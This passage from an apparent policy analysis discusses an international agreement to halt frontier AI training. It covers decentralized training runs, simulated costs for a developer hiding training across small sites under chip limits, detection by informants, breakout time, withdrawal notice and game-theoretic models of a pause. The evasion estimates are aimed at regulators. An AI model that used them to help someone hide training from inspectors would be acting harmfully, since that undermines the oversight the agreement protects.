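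Attacking an outsider would also be harder to justify than punishing a member that had cheated, since the outsider would have broken no promise.

### Two powers and everyone else

Many governments would object that the United States and China had no right to decide this for them. India made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their bombs and forbade everyone else to build any. Finke notes that 95 states have signed a later treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, and that none of them has nuclear weapons.

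The MIRI draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because its limits on training would bind the United States and China as tightly as anyone else. But those two countries would start with about 82% of the world's computing power and most of its best models. The limits would keep a government that hoped to build its own AI industry from catching up.

Supporters can reply that superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, including in countries that build no AI. That is a good reason for other countries to want a halt, and also a reason to give them a say in how it works.

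Resentment would make the agreement harder to enforce. Chip tracking depends on customs officers and police in countries such as Malaysia, and a government that thought the rules unjust might not look very hard for smugglers. It might also welcome companies that other countries had driven out.

Scher and colleagues expect the executive council to admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but want to keep it small so it can change the rules quickly. This approach would favor countries like the Netherlands over countries like Indonesia or Nigeria. Rotating seats without a veto would let other regions state their views and should not slow decisions much. Guaranteed access to computing power, written into the agreement, would probably matter more to poorer countries than a seat.

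The United States and China could also take the rules to the United Nations Security Council, where both are permanent members. In 2004 the council ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The order bound India, Pakistan and Israel even though they had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution on AI would give the coalition a legal basis for acting against outsiders. Russia, France or Britain could veto it, so the United States and China would have to persuade at least those three.

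## Open collectives and training spread over small clusters

Limits on chips rest on the assumption that training a strong model takes a large data center, which inspectors can find and watch. Researchers have weakened that assumption by training models on small clusters connected over the internet. No group is known to have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP this way, but one simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could do so in about two years.

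### One developer or many volunteers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one developer runs the whole job on computers in several places. In decentralized training, many people or companies contribute their own computers, and no central body directs them.

Large AI companies already train across several data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, partly because enough electricity is hard to get in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a single run that would draw 10 gigawatts. An agreement would still cover such a project, since every site would be large and one company would be responsible for all of them. Distributed training could get around the agreement's limits only if a developer can split the work among sites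 too small to need registration.

Decentralized training may leave nobody to hold responsible. Closing one site does not stop a network that keeps running whenever a member leaves. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training network in mid-2025, though some developers were aiming for one. They also see benefits in decentralized training, which could let people help train a model on private data, such as records from their cars, without handing the data over, and might make control of AI less concentrated.

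### Training over slow connections

Home internet connections are far too slow to exchange weight changes after every step, as ordinary training requires. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

Low-communication training lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then share only the total change. In one set of experiments, sites worked alone for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality, which cut communication 500-fold. Sites also compress what they send. For a model with 72 billion weights, a full update is about 290 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The developers of one such model compressed its updates 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes.

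Training with less communication between sites takes more computing power, because the copies of the model drift apart while the sites work alone. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. By Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

Another method splits the model so that each participant holds only some of its layers. Home computers with little memory can then join, but they have to exchange data much more often.

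Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, since machines can attempt tasks without much contact with each other. The startup Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines for its 2025 model INTELLECT-2. The machines attempting tasks used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares four training runs conducted over the internet. The FLOP totals for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B come from the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token.

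| Run | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | up to 14 sites at once |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | about 17 at once, at least 70 in all |
| Orion-100B | June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | 48 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3×10^22 | 330 |

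Orion-100B has the most weights, but Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as a test of the method, and the team stopped training after two days to save money. Covenant-72B used the most total computation, about half the FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their model scored 67.1% on a general-knowledge test, against 65.6% for a Meta model of similar size from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, 2026) likewise compares the model to one people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

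Anyone could join the Covenant run without approval, but few could afford to. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, so the MIRI draft would have required every participant to register. Pluralis-8B was closer to a volunteer project. Most of its contributors used consumer chips, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. The run still reached 63% of a data center's efficiency.

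Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Growth has since slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, which is roughly fivefold growth a year.

If an agreement froze the frontier, the collectives would have to grow a thousandfold to reach it. That would take a little over two years at the faster rate and more than four at the slower one, provided they could find the chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could complete a run of 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 20 times the MIRI limit but 4% of the estimate for Grok 4. A project that governments had banned as dangerous would probably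 attract fewer volunteers than one that studied diseases.

Open projects can also find a donor with a data center. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing power donated by the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The team publishes its code and training logs as it works. The planned total is about 2.7×10^24 FLOP on 11 racks of Nvidia chips, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). This is more than five times the Covenant total and well over the MIRI limit. But the run would be easy to stop, because inspectors would need to visit only the owner of those racks.

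### What a determined developer could do

A developer trying to hide would behave differently from these collectives. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates such a developer, which keeps each site within the draft's 16-chip limit. Rahman works at MIRI, so the simulation tests the institute's own proposal.

The sites communicate at 100 megabits a second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, while inspectors search for them. The developer has about two years to finish training. Today a run that long would make little sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. An agreement that slowed progress would remove much of that disadvantage.

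| Target FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | FLOP a data center would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 3.8×10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

In the larger runs, the last column falls well below the first because small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. Even the $3.8 billion project would produce a model equivalent to one trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.

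The first row adds little, since Scher and colleagues had already calculated that a single 16-chip cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. The second row is more worrying because many companies and some individuals could spend $31 million, and 34 sites might be few enough to hide.

The last row shows how much the 16-chip limit can delay a training run even when it fails to prevent one. The developer would have about 75,000 H100-equivalents. In one data center, at 40% of top speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks instead of two years. A government able to hide even 10,000 chips at a single site could complete the run in under a year, so it would have little reason to scatter them.

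These results rely on a large extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, each with no more than 16 billion weights, and the simulation goes up to 250 times as many copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. The cost estimates include hardware but not staff or electricity. But Covenant-72B achieved much stronger compression than Rahman had first assumed, and the methods are still improving.

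### Finding and limiting small sites

Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and a training site could need less bandwidth than an average American household has. Slowing everyone's connection would hinder private groups, but it would be extremely disruptive for the public. Ansari adds that classifiers designed to recognize AI training become less accurate when a developer splits the work among several cloud providers. Existing legal thresholds depend on companies reporting their own FLOP, which a developer in hiding would not do.

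Informants are more promising, because a scattered project needs people to buy, install and repair equipment in many places. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of being reported each year (an invented figure). A network of 34 sites would then have an even chance of lasting two years without a report, and a network of 625 would have almost no chance. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, which can intimidate their staff. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

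A single report might not end the project, because some recent methods let a training run continue after it loses several sites. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit the whole suspected network at once. A chip registry would help them map the network. A scattered project is also harder to supply from unregistered stock because it needs more chips than a centralized one.

Rahman also proposes requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft's limit covers only computing speed, so a cluster of chips with a lot of memory for their speed can hold a large model and stay under the limit. With the memory rule, the largest model that fits at an unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. To get an equally good model, the developer would need about five times as many sites.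 The cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP would rise by about half, to roughly $46 million.

An extra $15 million would not stop a rich developer. The larger number of sites probably matters more, since each one adds people who might talk. The burden on everyone else would be small, because a standard eight-chip research server has only half the memory the limit allows.

### Who answers for a shared model

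The open runs so far have had organizers whom a government could hold responsible. Software run by Covenant's organizers chose which contributions to accept, and Pluralis operated the service that admitted new machines. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B all exceeded 10^22 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have required someone to submit each run's code and data for approval.

Responsibility is less clear when people take turns improving a model. Covenant ran on Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. After the Covenant team left, the network was planning to train a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). In August the same part of the network produced a much smaller model, with 8.6 billion weights. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition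 in which participants repeatedly tried to improve this shared model. Of 2,163 attempts, 203 succeeded, and each success became the new starting point. Participants chose their own data and chips, and the published description gives no total for the computing power they used.

If each of the 203 successful participants had used 10^21 FLOP, none would have needed permission under the MIRI draft, yet together they would have used twice the draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Regulators could instead count all the training a model has received since its original release. A late contributor might then break the law because of strangers' earlier work, so it would be fairer to put the main duty on whoever organizes the effort or publishes the result.

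Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes legally responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few volunteers would reach that level.

Developers can also combine released models, for instance by averaging the weights of several versions of the same model. This takes almost no computation, so it would stay under a FLOP limit. The combined model can have skills that different groups trained separately, though it is seldom much more capable than the best of the originals. To cover combined models, an agreement would have to require tests of what the finished model can do.

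### What hosts and internet providers could do

Most open projects depend on a few companies to distribute their work, such as Hugging Face for models and GitHub for code. Both could require uploaders to state which models they started from and how much computing power they added. They could also test popular models before listing them, and remove those that broke the rules.

When the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program for disguising cryptocurrency payments, in 2022, GitHub took down the code and suspended the developers' accounts. The program kept running on the Ethereum network, where nobody could switch it off. An appeals court later ruled that the Treasury could not sanction code that no one owns or controls, but in 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers. Governments may therefore find it easier to punish a network's organizers than to stop the network once it can run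 without them.

Internet providers could block a project's known addresses under a court order, but could not recognize hidden training from its traffic. Storage companies could do more to stop a project. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through accounts at a single American company, Cloudflare, which could have closed them. Governments could also forbid exchanges from trading the cryptocurrency that pays contributors. At $50 an hour each, 17 participants cost about $20,000 a day, and few would continue for long without pay.

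These measures work best against groups that recruit in public, but they would also burden many harmless projects. Governments could reduce that burden by exempting small training runs and offering open projects time on monitored clusters. Researchers who want to study models in public would then have less reason to join a network that nobody can inspect.

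## How much breakout time is enough

Breakout time is long enough if the other parties can respond to a breakout before it succeeds:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Even after the other parties detect a breakout, they can be slow to decide and act. Israel gave American officials its evidence of Syria's secret reactor in April 2007 and bombed the reactor five months later, in September, even though the target was a single building in a country that could not hit back very hard. The United States and China would probably take longer to decide to attack each other, though they could resume their own AI research much sooner.

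A prepared company with 870,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week, and no government would respond that fast. If the parties leave that many chips in service, the extra time to respond has to come from the research a defector would still need to do before it could train a dangerous model.

### Aiming for two to three years

The advocate who proposed deleting the strongest models in September 2026 wanted a breakout time of at least two to three years, measured to the point where an AI could carry out AI research entirely by itself or help someone create and release a deadly virus.

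The target is this long mainly because estimates of AI breakout time are unreliable. The negotiators of the Iran deal could count centrifuges, and they settled for one year. If an estimate for AI turned out to be three times too long, a three-year target would still leave one year, but a one-year target would leave only four months. The advocate thought slow-moving institutions would need about a year to react, but admitted that this figure was somewhat arbitrary.

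The same person thought developers were only one or two years from AI that could do research on its own. Stopping where they are would therefore not provide two to three years of breakout time, and the parties would have to give up some of their models or chips. The target also looks demanding under the formula given earlier from *Agreements Have a Clock*. With a fixed amount of computing power, the parties would have to stop about a tenth of the way along the paper's capability scale to keep two years of breakout time. Even stopping at the start of the scale, when AI can take over a developer's programming, would leave only 32 months.

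### Notice before leaving

A country that leaves lawfully has to warn the others. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70% of a sample of international agreements let members withdraw. Rules on notice are meant to stop members from leaving suddenly to take advantage of the others. According to theories summarized in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), these rules may also make joining more attractive, because each member knows that it can leave and that its rivals can't leave suddenly.

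| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| New START (2010) | 3 months |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months, after an initial 3 years |
| MIRI draft agreement | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which would be shorter than the notice in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Such short notice is unusual for a treaty whose members would have strong reasons to cheat. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that treaties with enforcement problems tend to require longer notice.

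Finke keeps the notice period short so that members can withdraw in time to compete with outsiders. In the earlier example, a newcomer that already had 100,000 chips needed about five and a half months to build a data center and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. A member that gave notice on the day the newcomer began construction could start training after four months. If it had a prepared company with the same number of chips, it would finish about a week before the newcomer. With 12 months' notice, it would finish almost eight months after the newcomer. The MIRI draft can use the 12-month period because its members would try to stop the newcomer instead of racing it. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

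A four-month notice period could add less than four months to breakout time, because the departing country could lawfully spend it hiring staff, collecting data and testing code. That preparation took an unprepared owner three months in the earlier example, so the country might be ready to start a large run as soon as the limits ceased to apply. The other members could also use the four months to prepare.

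A notice period also depends on the departing country's willingness to obey the treaty until the period ends. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months ended, after talks with the United States. When it left in January 2003, it argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The Paris Agreement's exit rules worked better. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the rules delayed its exit until November 2020, and the country rejoined under President Biden 107 days later. Waiting did the United States little harm, however. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would have much more reason to ignore the rules, and one running a secret program would give no notice.

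### How long a follower needs to catch up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote *Agreements Have a Clock* to work out how long two rival countries could sustain a pause. In the main example, both countries stop improving their AI when the follower is six months behind the leader, and the follower then resumes in secret. Gan defines the leader's response window as the time until the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own program.

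The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes the gap by a fixed amount each month, a. It also copies the leader, by learning its methods or training on its models' answers, and this diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, d. If G is the size of the gap, it therefore shrinks by a + dG a month. The ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops is u = dG/a. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

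T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Suppose u is 3.9, so diffusion accounts for 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress. A follower that kept pace six months behind covered a sixth of the gap each month. Diffusion supplied 80% of that, so d is about 13% a month. T is then 1.59 ÷ 0.133, or 12 months.

The follower needs twice as long as its original lag because the leader is no longer producing anything new to copy. As the gap narrows, diffusion slows, and the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

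During the pause, however, both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles research speed. A secret program that starts a year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and one that starts two years in would do it four times as fast.

| Start of the secret program | Speed of own research | u | Catch-up time by the formula | Catch-up time in Gan's full model |
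|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 1 | 3.9 | 12 months | 12 months |
| After 1 year | 2 | 1.95 | 8.2 months | 8.6 months |
| After 2 years | 4 | 0.98 | 5.1 months | 5.7 months |

The full model gives slightly different figures because it also lets research speed up while the follower catches up. In both versions, the response window shrinks by more than half in two years, even though neither country breaks the agreement and the visible gap between them does not change.

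A fixed standard for inspectors would therefore fail. If inspectors could reliably find a secret program within ten months, the leader would be safe at first. But a year later, a follower with a secret program would overtake the leader in 8.6 months, before inspectors found the program.

### What each side would pay for monitoring

More monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but only if both countries are willing to pay for it. Gan models this as a game in which each country either pauses or advances. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

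| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheater also gets 1.0. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying if its chance of success is at most (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. Inspectors therefore need only a 32% chance of finding a secret program within the window.

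If hidden programs are detected at a steady rate of m per month, the chance of detecting one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. For a 12-month window, this requires m to be about 0.032, which means programs would stay hidden for an average of 31 months.

Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the monitoring rate, m, so the highest acceptable rate is about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that rate before rounding gives the shortest workable window, 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After two years, deterring the follower would cost each country 1.8, which is more than the 1.5 gained by cooperating, so both would rather race.

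Gan varies these assumptions to see how much longer or shorter an agreement might last.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time or decisive lead needed | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
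| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.89 months | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.89 months | never |

Halving the cost of monitoring has the largest benefit. The planned pause is 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheater would not have time to catch up before the leader was due to restart, so the agreement in effect lasts for the whole pause.

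Shared safety research makes cooperation worth more. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Cutting the game's 10% risk by the same proportion raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

Inspectors would have to check that this research was really about safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators would find this very difficult, because most research would probably mix safety with capability. It instead proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from a set share of their computing power, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would help its competitors as much as itself. Gan assumes that safety research has no effect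 on capability, so the estimate of six and a half extra months is probably too optimistic.

Breakout time is shorter when rivals are closer in strength. A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power can catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone, and the gains from research don't fade as those from copying do. Deterring this follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much, since 3.45 months of breakout time would then be enough. If the countries have equally capable AI, a cheater is ahead from the first day, and breakout time depends on how long a lead it needs before the other country can no longer respond.

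### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. No evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a guess. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the required window would rise to 8.6 months and the agreement would last about a year.

The 12-month catch-up time is also an input rather than a finding. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, along with a lead of four to eight months, and worked backward to find how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. The answer is 80% for a six-month lead and ranges from 58% to 94% across leads of four to eight months.

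The follower might also catch up sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months for the nearest Chinese company. This is less than 6.89 months, so under Gan's other assumptions an agreement would be impossible from the start.

Gan's follower also does its own research only 13% as fast as the leader would at the same level, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States, which by Gan's rule for research speed would make Chinese research about 37% as fast. Gan also tests more evenly matched rivals, including followers at 27% and 42%. The agreement lasts eight months with the first and two and a half months with the second.

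The game also assumes milder risks than the rest of the model. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% with a 36-month pause and 80% with a race. With those figures, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to resume is not believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger therefore can't rely on a threat to resume racing and would need another response, such as destroying the defector's data centers.

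Even when monitoring is just strong enough to deter, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. This may be acceptable if both governments calculate as Gan supposes, but a reckless or badly informed leader might still cheat. The next table shows the chance that a secret program would stay hidden if both countries paid for the most monitoring they would accept in Gan's game. The last column assumes the others need six months to decide and act.

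| Breakout time | Hidden until it succeeds | Hidden until less than six months remain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.89 months | 68% | 95% |
| 1 year | 51% | 72% |
| 2 years | 26% | 37% |
| 3 years | 14% | 19% |

This is a good argument for the two-to-three-year target. Seven months may be enough to make cheating a poor bet, but it would seldom be enough to stop a government that cheated anyway. As in the earlier detection example, a carefully hidden program would have better odds than these.

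Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the follower in the main example would not win the race. If it cheated from the first day, it would pass the frozen leader after a year. But the leader could wait until the pause ended in month 36, restart, and still be the first, in month 39.6, to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The follower's breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for launching cyberattacks.

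If finishing first is what counts, the leader is the more dangerous cheater. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrank as the stock of chips grew, the agreement might last only until month 12.4. Gan also assumes that a follower that responds in time returns to an even race, which is hard to believe when its research is about an eighth as fast as the leader's. In practice, China, the follower, might need some other way to punish an American breakout.

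### What changes if the chips are frozen

The window shrinks in Gan's example because the stock of chips keeps growing. If the stock and methods stayed the same, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months, however long the pause had lasted. If chips wore out and were not replaced, the catch-up time would increase, reaching about 18 months once half had failed.

However, methods can keep improving after chips are frozen. The table shows how long the response window would stay above 6.89 months at different rates of improvement. It counts better methods as extra chips, as in the earlier calculation for secret programs, and keeps Gan's other figures.

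| Yearly growth | What it could represent | Window lasts |
|---|---|---|
| none | Chips and methods both frozen | indefinitely |
| 1.25-fold | Slowest chip growth in Plan A after 2034 | 11 years |
| 1.5-fold | Frozen chips, methods held back by regulators | 6 years |
| 2-fold | Fastest chip growth in Plan A after 2034 | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | Frozen chips, methods improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite | 2 years |
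| 4-fold | Gan's main example, with chips doubling every six months | 19 months |

Freezing chips alone would extend Gan's agreement by only about six months if methods kept improving threefold a year. If they improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the window would last only about a year. Limits on research therefore matter at least as much to the response window as limits on chips, but inspectors would find the research limits much harder to enforce.

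Plan A's final pause would last about five years. By this arithmetic, the window would stay long enough only if the stock of chips grew by no more than about 65% a year and methods did not improve. If regulators let methods improve 1.5-fold a year, the stock would have to grow by less than 10% a year.

Slowing the spread of methods would help too. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security for weights and code might slow diffusion, but Plan A's publication rule would speed it up.

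If the parties cannot limit growth, they could require faster detection each year or agree to a shorter pause. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely raising the limits. If its members could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke's cap applies to training runs, so the stock of chips could keep growing throughout. If it grew at Gan's rate, the response window would become too short less than a third of the way through the term.
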